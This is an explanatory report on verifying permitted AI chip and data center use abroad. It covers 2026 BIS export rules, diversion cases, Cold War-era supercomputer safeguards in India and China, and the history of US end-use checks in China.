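# On-Site Verification of Permitted Chip and Data Center Use in Rival States

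## What has to be verified, and why a rival state makes it hard

On-site verification of compute means sending people to a data center, factory or warehouse abroad to check that advanced chips are at the location specified in a permit and are used only for the work it allows. "Compute" is computing power, especially the power used to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of the permits are American, because American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The buyer may be in China, or in a third country from which China could obtain the chips or the use of them. A visit needs the consent of the host state, the country where the site is located.

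### Why permit anything, and what a permit can restrict

A ban is easier to check than a permit. Under a ban, every chip found is a violation, while under a permit the same chip may be lawful or not, depending on who runs it and for what. Governments permit some sales anyway, partly because the same chips have very different uses. *Export Controls* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, names medical diagnosis and the modeling of nuclear explosions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also sets out a strategic case for sales and the objections to it. Supporters argue that sales earn money for US firms and may keep Chinese firms reliant on them, and that a ban could push China to build its own chips faster. Critics answer that sales fill gaps in China's supply, and that Chinese policy aims at self-reliance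 in any case.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule that opened a path to China for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, shows how much a permit can restrict at once. For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. BIS presumes against any later transfer to another party inside China, which ties the chips to the approved buyer. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and the buyer must screen out military users. The chips may not be used for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. A buyer that rents out the chips also may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the trained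 model) to users whom the license does not cover.

The same rule has a ceiling for each chip, which BIS expresses in total processing performance, or TPP. The definition that BIS published in the Federal Register (2023) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these combines a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2. Bit length is the size of the largest number that enters the multiplication. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The January rule covers chips below 21,000. TPP is a peak figure from the manufacturer's own publicity, so it describes what a chip could do: a chip that sits idle has the same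 TPP as one that trains a model day and night.

### Four questions for a verifier

A verifier may want to know whether the chips are there, who controls them, who uses them, and what they compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses three categories (end location, end user and end use). It helps to treat control and use separately because the company that controls the chips in a rented data center is usually not the one that uses them.

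Visual inspection works best for checking whether the declared chips are present. Inspectors can count machines, read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare them with a list, but they often lack a current list. BIS holds license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative shipments, not current inventory, and that the general US record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory log. Even without a list, a visitor can notice that a building could not hold the number of chips supposedly inside it. For finding chips beyond those declared, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a different method, "power accounting", which compares the electricity the declared chips should draw with the electricity the site actually draws.

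Inspectors have to trace who controls a data center through company registers, shareholdings and lists of directors, because a walk through the building does not show it. A buyer with something to hide will put shell companies between itself and the data center. US rules depend heavily on who controls the buyer, because the license requirement for advanced chips follows the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance in May. The requirement applies to parents in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A data center in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company therefore counts as a Chinese buyer under this rule.

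A rented server also looks the same whoever rents it. To learn who uses the chips, a verifier needs customer contracts, billing records and the logs that show which machines the operator assigned to whom. The operator keeps all of these and can falsify them. Even accurate records may show only part of a customer's work, because the customer can spread it over several providers.

What the chips compute is the hardest thing to establish. Avellar and Grunewald give the usual formula for the amount of work: peak speed × utilization × active time × number of chips. A visitor can count the chips and look up their peak speed, but utilization and active time have to come from logs or power meters. For example, 1,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in thirty days at 40 percent utilization. At 10 percent they would perform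 a quarter as many, and the hall would look the same to a visitor.

That sum shows how much work was done but not what it was for. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that power draw may help distinguish developing an AI model from its everyday use, a coarse but useful distinction. Comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business is easier, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low in effectiveness because a front company can have any line of business. They also concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, so a check that looks only for heavy users could miss them.

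### Chips that leave, and chips that stay

Diversion means moving a controlled item, or its use, to a person, place or purpose that the permit does not allow. In physical diversion, the chips leave the site. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, accusing them of diverting "massive quantities" of AI servers to customers in China through a sale that listed a company in Southeast Asia as the buyer. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the charges, the real servers were long gone, and the defendants filled the warehouse with thousands of replicas. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and a helper using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas. Prosecutors say the replicas were later reused to fool a Commerce Department audit.

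If the allegations are true, even the easiest of the four questions takes more than visual inspection to answer. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of the people who receive them, test whether the machines run, and examine the stickers for tampering. A stronger but slower test is to verify a powered-on chip's identity using the cryptographic key inside it.

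In remote diversion, the chips stay where they are and a forbidden customer uses them over a network, so a serial-number check would find nothing wrong. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Chinese companies could use this route to reach advanced chips they could not import. In July 2026, US export rules still did not directly regulate such cloud access.

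That changed on November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to align the protections on remote access with those on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data center or across several that work as one. About 570 chips just under the January ceiling would reach that figure. The duty can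 also arise after delivery, because an operator that later takes on such a customer needs a license for the change even if no chips move.

Under the November rule, BIS does not require the license for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows its users. This exemption will be awkward to police because two Chinese customers could rent identical machines in the same hall, one lawfully and one not, depending only on what the machines compute.

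### The host state's side

A suspect data center may be in a third country. In the same rule, BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. But a rival has more reasons than most host countries to keep inspectors out.

Sovereignty is the most general obstacle, because officials of one state have no right to enforce its law on the soil of another. Fear of spying is more concrete. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald recommend, the company hands over a floor plan or rack map and a full inventory before the visit starts. An inspector has good reason to ask for these documents, but a hostile intelligence service would also want them before a sabotage operation or a cyberattack, and the host cannot know who will read them later. Inspections also threaten trade secrets, since billing records and usage logs reveal an operator's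 customers and how much computing each of them buys. Answering the questions that a walk through the hall leaves open would therefore expose the host's most sensitive information.

After Washington approved the H20, a chip that Nvidia had modified to meet US limits, the Chinese government raised its own security concerns about the chip. The Congressional Research Service thinks that China may use such concerns to press for technology disclosures and better chips. The concerns may also be sincere, and a government that distrusts the hardware is unlikely to welcome US officials who come to inspect it. China can also put pressure on the US. In July 2025, BIS dropped its license requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, and inspection rights would probably be subject to similar bargaining. The Congressional Research Service also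 reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed end users in China, but it does not elaborate.

A host may also demand that its own inspectors be allowed into the inspecting state's data centers in return. The January rule gives China no such right, and could not easily do so, because the rule is a condition of sale.

### A condition of sale and a treaty duty

A supplier's condition binds the exporter and the buyer, who accept it to get the goods, but the host state has promised nothing and can delay or refuse a visit. The supplier can respond by refusing to sell or by punishing the host state. BIS threatened such punishment in November, when it listed import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. The main advantage of a supplier's condition is that one government can set it up alone and quickly. However, it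 covers only the supplier's own goods, and it becomes harder to enforce once the buyer has the chips or can get good ones elsewhere.

Under a treaty, the host state itself accepts the duty in advance, as does every other party. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, with inspections carried out by an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). No such treaty exists for compute, but there are drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by researchers, would require all parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites. Sensitive facilities might allow foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated methods. If the verification methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off,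 and inspectors or another approved method would confirm that it stayed off. A treaty can also cover places that no supplier knows about. Baker and colleagues discuss inspections for undeclared clusters, and visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms. However, rivals have to agree on all this first, and each will bargain over what inspectors may see on its territory.

### Four measures, and the trouble with a clean record

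Four measures make it possible to compare such different systems. Access covers what inspectors may enter, examine, copy and measure, and whether they can visit undeclared sites. Frequency covers how often they visit, how much notice they give, and what share of the sites they reach. Confidentiality covers what the host may conceal from inspectors and how they must protect what they learn. The record of detecting diversion covers what the checks have found, compared with what was discovered by other means.

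This last measure matters most and is the easiest to misread, because a record with no detections can mean either that everyone complied or that inspectors missed the violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure in part to the agency's heavy reliance on mechanical checks of individual facilities.

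The value of a clean visit depends on the chance that it would have exposed cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that one site in five cheats, and that a cheating site has shipped away 5 percent of its chips. An inspector who checks 60 serial numbers at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing, provided the stickers are genuine. If all 60 chips are there, the probability that the site is cheating falls from 20 percent to a little over 1 percent. If the cheating is remote, every chip is in place and the inspector cannot detect it, so the probability stays at 20 percent after a clean visit.

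## Supercomputers sold under on-site safeguards, 1980s to 2000s

From the mid-1980s, the United States sold supercomputers, the fastest scientific computers of their day, to countries it did not fully trust, on condition that buyers used them only for agreed civilian work. The same machine could forecast the monsoon or help design a nuclear weapon, which makes these sales the closest precedent for permitted AI chips. Japan was the other main supplier, and the two governments had coordinated their controls since 1984, according to a 1998 GAO review. Some early safeguards restricted who had access to the machines. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), a record of a meeting in Washington, mentions an existing ban on access by nationals of the countries that Western export controls targeted during the Cold War. Japan had already refused three dozen visa applications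 to enforce the ban.

### What a safeguard plan required

By the 2000s the conditions were set out in a standard document, the security safeguard plan, which the buyer signed as a condition of the export license. Under the terms given in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the buyer could use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved, and never for nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The buyer needed BIS's permission to transfer the machine, upgrade it or combine it with others. The computer had to be in a secure building, and its software had to restrict access to authorized users and log their activity. Security staff at the site vetted the users, inspected programs where necessary, removed any that broke the license conditions, and kept the logs for at least two years.

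Remote use needed separate approval. The plan defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program, so a bank clerk who sent transactions to an approved program did not have it. The distinction is still useful because it separates customers who run their own code from those who only use a finished service.

US officials could inspect the site on short notice. They could analyze any program that had run on the machine, compare current and archived logs with the licensed uses, and check who the users were. On paper, an inspector could therefore learn what the machine computed, as well as where it was and who used it.

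The US government made little use of such rights. Licenses in the 1990s could provide for short-notice inspections and remote electronic monitoring, but Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said they may have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did so. They regarded monitoring as ultimately the responsibility of the exporter, which had an interest in making further sales.

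### The Crays in India

The United States and India struggled to agree on terms for India's first American supercomputer, which Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's government wanted for monsoon forecasts. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that, after a year of deadlock, Washington was widely thought to have dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections. India had opposed both as infringements of its sovereignty.

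The two governments signed in October 1987, after India settled for a weaker machine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India had wanted Cray Research's two-processor XMP-24 but got the single-processor XMP-14. Selling a weaker machine is a safeguard that does not require on-site inspection. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) dedicated the computer in March 1989.

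Americans ended up with physical control of the computer, whatever Washington had conceded in 1986. Jagdish Shukla, the meteorologist in charge of setting up the system, later described high fences, layers of guards with rifles, and a machine room that only Cray employees and US citizens could enter, as reported in ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*. The computer stayed under direct US security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*.

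Some evidence suggests that the access rules worked. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the center had turned away scientists who wanted the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the episode as proof that its safeguards were sufficient, according to a March 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). The rejection shows that the center enforced its list of users. But these scientists had asked openly, so it is weak evidence that a forecaster with a valid account could not have run a program for someone else.

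The next sale fell through because of a dispute over safeguards. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep it away from nuclear weapons and missile work, and India gave up in December 1992. By then Indian scientists had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the unsold Cray, and that India could use it in its nuclear program or sell it to anyone. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a think tank that opposed the sale, still considered the outcome a success because India had been forced to develop its own machine. The loss of the sale may well have delayed India, but it also left the United States with no right to check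 how the Param was used. GAO reported that American officials later wanted to test the Param's performance but could not get access.

### Monitors at China's weather computers

American officials had reason to worry about weather computers in China. In August 1994, the CIA's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research reported in *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994) that nuclear weapons work was being done on a Chinese-built supercomputer at the national meteorological center in Beijing. The office thought weapons researchers were most likely testing software before receiving their own Galaxy-II that November, though actual design work was possible. Weather forecasting used the machine for at least four to six hours a day, which could have left many hours for other work.

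The analysts warned that a Cray at the same center would be much more useful to the weapons researchers, and that safeguards "could detect but not prevent" such a diversion. They noted that the center was relatively open and that foreigners there might notice nuclear modeling, but they thought the Chinese researchers might accept the risk of being caught. Because the Galaxy-II was a Chinese machine, no safeguard plan covered it, and the United States had to rely on intelligence to learn about its use.

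China's weather service also bought a series of large IBM machines, and the US government required an American citizen to check the logs. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who was tuning the weather software on site, did the checking. He told The Next Platform that the logs recorded every run, including its length and the name of the program. Every three months he sorted the entries by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM's Washington office passed to the government. Embassy and Defense Department officials sometimes visited to ask for his impressions, but he never saw anything suspicious.

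A log of this kind records that a job ran but not what it calculated, and, as Christidis pointed out, nobody would give a nuclear simulation an incriminating file name. Unlike a visiting official, however, he worked at the site, held "all the keys" and knew how the forecasting programs normally behaved because he had tuned them. To pass as a forecast, a weapons simulation would have needed a plausible run time, user and schedule, quarter after quarter. His clean record is therefore stronger evidence than a single clean visit, although it rests on his own account and his employer was selling the machines.

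The Hong Kong Observatory accepted equally strict limits on a Cray. Tech Monitor reported that the computer would stand behind a glazed wall under 24-hour camera surveillance, and that only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. One of the observatory's senior forecasters was barred. These arrangements probably reduced the hosts' control over their machines more than their secrecy, because a weather service publishes much of what it computes.

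### The 1998 rule: visit every machine

While some buyers had to accept guards and cameras, the US government exempted others from any safeguard plan. It rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of theoretical peak performance like today's TPP. From January 1996, exporters could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license to civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Sales above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers or buyers linked to weapons proliferation still required a license, but the seller had to judge whether a buyer fell into either group. GAO found that the number of licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

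The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that US officials had voted against a sale to an Israeli site that was off-limits to Americans, because nobody could safeguard the machine there. After the change, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, so the sale could go ahead.

In 1997 it emerged that US companies had sold computers to Russian nuclear laboratories and a Chinese military institute without licenses. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, the annual defense policy law. Exporters had to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Commerce also had to conduct a post-shipment verification of every computer above that level exported to tier 3 on or after November 18, 1997, whether or not the export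 was licensed. The law set no deadline for these visits.

GAO published the results of the first year in 1999:

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
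| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Of the 286 computers that Commerce had not checked, it could not visit 187, all of them in China. China first agreed to visits in June 1998, and a further understanding followed in 2004. Of the 187 computers, 105 had left the United States before the 1998 agreement, and the other 82 lacked the Chinese end-user certificate it required. The limits of China's consent therefore kept Commerce from visiting 48 percent of the year's exports. Most visits to the other unchecked computers were pending or planned. The law still increased the number of visits. Embassy staff had made only 20 in the previous three years, and teams from Washington had made another 19 in 1997.

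Commerce's teams usually had two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or region. They recorded the computer's serial number, checked for upgrades if possible, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of military ownership, including security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. Staff at the US national laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used and that the visiting officials had no specific training in detecting this. An expert could learn more from the machine's internal data, but GAO called this costly and intrusive.

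Commerce rated all 104 visits favorable, which meant that an official had seen the computer and that nothing contradicted the terms of the export. One further check, still incomplete, found a possible diversion in which a distributor had sold two computers to a military buyer. BIS's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003) reports that Sun, a California computer maker, exported two servers to Egypt in December 1997 knowing that the army would use them. These may be the same two computers, since the date, number and type of buyer fit. A visit can catch this kind of diversion because the machines have gone to the wrong owner.

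US agencies identified more suspect buyers through the notices before shipment than through the visits. In a little over a year, they objected to 101 of 938 proposed sales, mostly over possible military or proliferation links. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received such computers without a license.

### How the known diversions came to light

In February 1997, Sun exported a server without the required license to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a Chinese military institution that taught missile and rocket technology. Sun had sold it through a Hong Kong firm and understood it was going to a scientific institute near Beijing. US officials eventually traced it to a military research site 800 miles from Beijing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*.

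William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the New York Times that existing safeguards had caught the diversion. The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* disputed this, saying that officials discovered it only after congressional committees asked them to investigate. Post-shipment visits could not have caught it, because China did not yet allow them, and the sale had no safeguard plan because it had no license. A State Department spokesman quoted by the Acronym Institute said that China regarded the sale as legal but cooperated in the computer's return.

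Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 in 2003 to settle charges over the Chinese and Egyptian sales and over breached conditions on eight export licenses. BIS also accused Sun of altering an end-user certificate and submitting the falsified version in response to a subpoena. The case shows the risk of relying on exporters to monitor their own customers.

The Russian sales involved more machines and became known early in 1997, after Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, spoke publicly about the purchases. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, and GAO counted 17 computers sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics admitted shipping a supercomputer to such a laboratory without a license, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*.

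Neither the Changsha server nor the Russian machines had gone through licensing, so their diversion does not show that safeguard plans failed. The Crays and IBM machines sold under safeguards have a much better record. The safeguards may be the reason, but a buyer who intended to misuse a computer also had good reason to get one without them.

### Why the visits lost their value

By 1999 the verification law was beginning to cover ordinary computers. BIS expected tens of thousands of machines at 2,000 MTOPS to be available within months, and US companies planned to sell single chips above that level by early 2000. In July 1999 the government raised the license threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS, but the threshold for required visits stayed at 2,000. Commerce warned that rising computing power and falling prices would soon make the visits impossible. GAO replied that Commerce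 had no analysis showing when that would happen.

Buyers could also stay below the threshold. GAO found that some exporters had withdrawn license applications and shipped computers under 2,000 MTOPS instead. A buyer could then add processors to such a machine or link several together, as India had done with the Param. US agencies told GAO they had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines. GAO suggested that the government study whether to rate each computer at the highest performance it could reach after upgrades, or to modify it physically so that nobody could upgrade it beyond the permitted level.

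### Does the objection apply to AI data centers?

A 1995 Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments listed six factors that affect how well a government can control computers: their processing power, how easily the owner can upgrade them, their size, the number sold, the sales channels, and the price of an entry-level system. GAO criticized the study for lacking evidence, but the six factors are a reasonable test for AI hardware.

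In size, price and number, large AI data centers are much easier to control than servers were in 1999. A large data center is already a cluster, and replacing its chips with weaker ones would take more chips, and so probably a bigger building and more electricity. An Nvidia H200 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is very hard to hide. Inspectors would visit sites rather than individual machines, and there are far fewer large sites than there were 2,000-MTOPS computers.

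The objection is stronger near the threshold in the November 2026 rule. About 570 chips would reach it, and they would draw roughly 400 kilowatts and could fit in rented space in an ordinary data center. As chips improve, fewer will be needed, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more small sites, as the 2,000-MTOPS limit did. An operator can still add servers after an inspector leaves, and resellers can still hide the real buyer. Individual servers are also portable, so someone has to count the chips even at a site that nobody could hide.

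Monitoring how machines are used is harder to apply to AI data centers. Christidis watched machines that belonged to one weather service and ran a familiar family of programs. A commercial AI data center may have many customers whose programs change often, and most of them would object to a supplier's employee reading their logs. Unless technical methods can check those workloads instead, the weather computers are a better model for a data center with one declared customer and a stable workload, where a resident monitor could learn what normal use looks like.

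## American end-use checks in China

BIS still sends officials to inspect exported goods, and these end-use checks now cover far more than computers. Some take place before BIS decides on a license and others after delivery. In China, the Ministry of Commerce decides whether and when a check happens, and much of the program's history is a dispute over that control.

### From the request to the rating

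An end-use check in China relies on paperwork completed before the goods ship. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) requires an End-User Statement from the Chinese ministry for most licensed exports worth more than $50,000. The importer has to obtain it, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. GAO reported in 2008 that the US-Chinese agreement on visits also required a statement for the shipment being checked. The ministry therefore knows in advance which buyers the Americans may ask to visit. A chip that reaches China through a front company in a third country has no statement, because nobody told either government where it was going.

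An export compliance specialist at BIS then chooses which shipments to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), which covers goods diverted to Russia and Belarus, describes specialists searching millions of shipping records largely by hand. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". The specialist also tries to get the license and its conditions, the invoice, the shipping papers and a description or photograph of the goods, so the officer knows what to look for.

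BIS next notifies the ministry. The company cannot accept a visit on its own authority, because the ministry announced in October 2007 that Chinese entities need its permission to host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls. Since 2022, BIS has allowed 60 days for a check to take place, so a company may have up to two months' warning.

Export control officers, who are BIS officials posted abroad, usually make the checks. In January 2024, two were posted in Beijing and one in Hong Kong, according to the *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024), Senate testimony by a senior BIS enforcement official. Commercial officers from US embassies can also make checks. The agreement with China is classified, so any rules it contains on minimum notice or on which Chinese officials may attend are not public.

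Under BIS's guidelines, as GAO described them, the officer must inspect the goods or the records of what became of them. The officer must also confirm that the goods are at the stated site and that the buyer is using them for the licensed purpose, and note any evasive answers. Inspecting records instead of goods makes sense for chemicals that a factory has used up, but it would be a poor way to check on AI chips.

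The ministry routinely "constrained" checks and sometimes allowed only half a day, according to Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Reading 60 serial numbers at three minutes each would take three hours, leaving little of a half-day for records or interviews.

Afterwards the officer writes a trip report and the specialist proposes one of three ratings, which a supervisor must approve:

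- Favorable: the buyer is complying with the license and US rules.
- Unfavorable: there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company could not be found or access was restricted.

An unfavorable rating should lead to a preliminary investigation. Both unfavorable and unverified ratings should put the company on an internal watch list, so that BIS reviews its next license application more closely.

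### The 2004 End-Use Visit Understanding

China agreed to some visits in 1998 but continued to limit their number and scope. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a US government news report, says that China had frustrated the American teams for years. In April 2004, a Chinese vice minister of commerce and Kenneth Juster, the head of BIS, set out new procedures in an exchange of letters called the End-Use Visit Understanding.

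Trade gave both sides a reason to settle. The Commerce Department said it hoped the deal would enable more high-technology exports to China, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. By October 2004, Juster was telling reporters that visits had become more routine.

According to GAO, the Understanding established protocols for post-shipment visits and raised the number that the United States could make. However, visits to check semiconductor equipment and materials remained limited. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for such exports to China, and 903 of them (62 percent) carried a condition that Commerce make a visit. That is about 150 licenses with this condition a year, for one industry in one country. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures* (2020) reports only about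 1,000 completed checks a year worldwide, for all kinds of goods, between 2013 and 2017. One visit can cover several licenses, but Commerce seems unlikely to have met all of those conditions.

GAO knew how many visits had taken place but could not publish the number. Commerce said disclosure would show violators which countries and goods it checked most, although the same information had previously been public. This is a reasonable concern about future targets but a weaker reason to withhold a six-year total. Without that total, nobody outside the government could tell whether the license conditions were being enforced.

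The Understanding also left room for dispute over new kinds of visit. According to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, the ministry did not agree to on-site reviews of validated end users until early 2009.

### A deadline for refusal

The arrangement later broke down. Kurland testified that before October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed a check in over two years. BIS responded on October 7, 2022, with a policy that penalized delays.

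BIS imposes the penalty through two lists. The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy and reliability BIS could not confirm. Exporters cannot use license exceptions to ship to a listed company, and must obtain a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no license. The Entity List is harsher. Exporters need a license to send a listed company some or all US-controlled goods, and BIS often reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

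Under the 2022 policy, BIS begins the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if a check has not taken place within 60 days of the request. If the host government's lack of cooperation blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which requires a majority vote by a committee drawn from several departments. A company whose check China blocks therefore has at least four months before the heavier penalty can apply. For companies already on the Unverified List, however, the second 60-day period started at once, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

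BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) changed the criteria so that BIS can put a company on the Entity List because of circumstances outside the company's control, including a host government that prevents a check. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* says that many Chinese companies had blamed their government's policies for checks they could not complete. Under the new policy, that excuse no longer protected them from being listed, so they had a reason to lobby the ministry.

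BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List on the same day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities. It also removed nine others after verifying them. Those removals are hard to reconcile with Kurland's statement that China had allowed no checks for two years, unless BIS verified the nine in some other way.

Cooperation improved quickly. In December 2022, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, reported a "change in attitude" at the ministry (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China by the time of a Senate hearing described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*, and more than 130 in the policy's first year. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*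 reports that, in a later round of listings, BIS removed another 27 organizations from the Unverified List after verifying them.

The policy probably accounts for much of the improvement, but perhaps not all. China lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier even without the policy. Estevez had noticed the change in attitude by then, so the end of the restrictions explains some of the later visits better than it explains the ministry's initial shift.

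This kind of pressure did not work on Russia. Over the same year, BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States had already been refusing to license most sensitive goods for Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so Moscow had little to gain by letting inspectors in. China still had a large legal trade in American technology to protect. The threat of a cutoff can work only while some trade remains, so a supplier that permits some chip sales has more leverage over inspections than one that bans them all.

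### How many checks, and what they found

The best public figures on China come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June. It counts the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together:

| Fiscal year | Verifications approved | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications per 100,000 exports |
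|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | 9.7 |
| Total | 642 | 9,349,553 | 6.9 |

The numbers for 2020 to 2022 do not necessarily contradict Kurland. Approved verifications may not have taken place, and some were in Hong Kong, where BIS has its own officer. The last column also makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are not sensitive. BIS made this objection to the May audit, pointing out that shipments of farm products do not need national security checks.

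Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reported that BIS made more than 1,100 checks worldwide in 2022. Kurland put the 2023 figure at over 1,500, then a record. The number of officers has hardly grown. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a plan to increase the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, but at a House hearing in 2026 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said there were "only 11", according to New Kerala (2026). If the three officers in Beijing and Hong Kong had made all the verifications approved in 2023, each would have had to make about 80, or three every two weeks.

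At the same hearing, David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, said he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for extended periods. This suggests that the improvement after 2022 had lasted, though his statement was cautious and his bureau had been losing track of its own checks.

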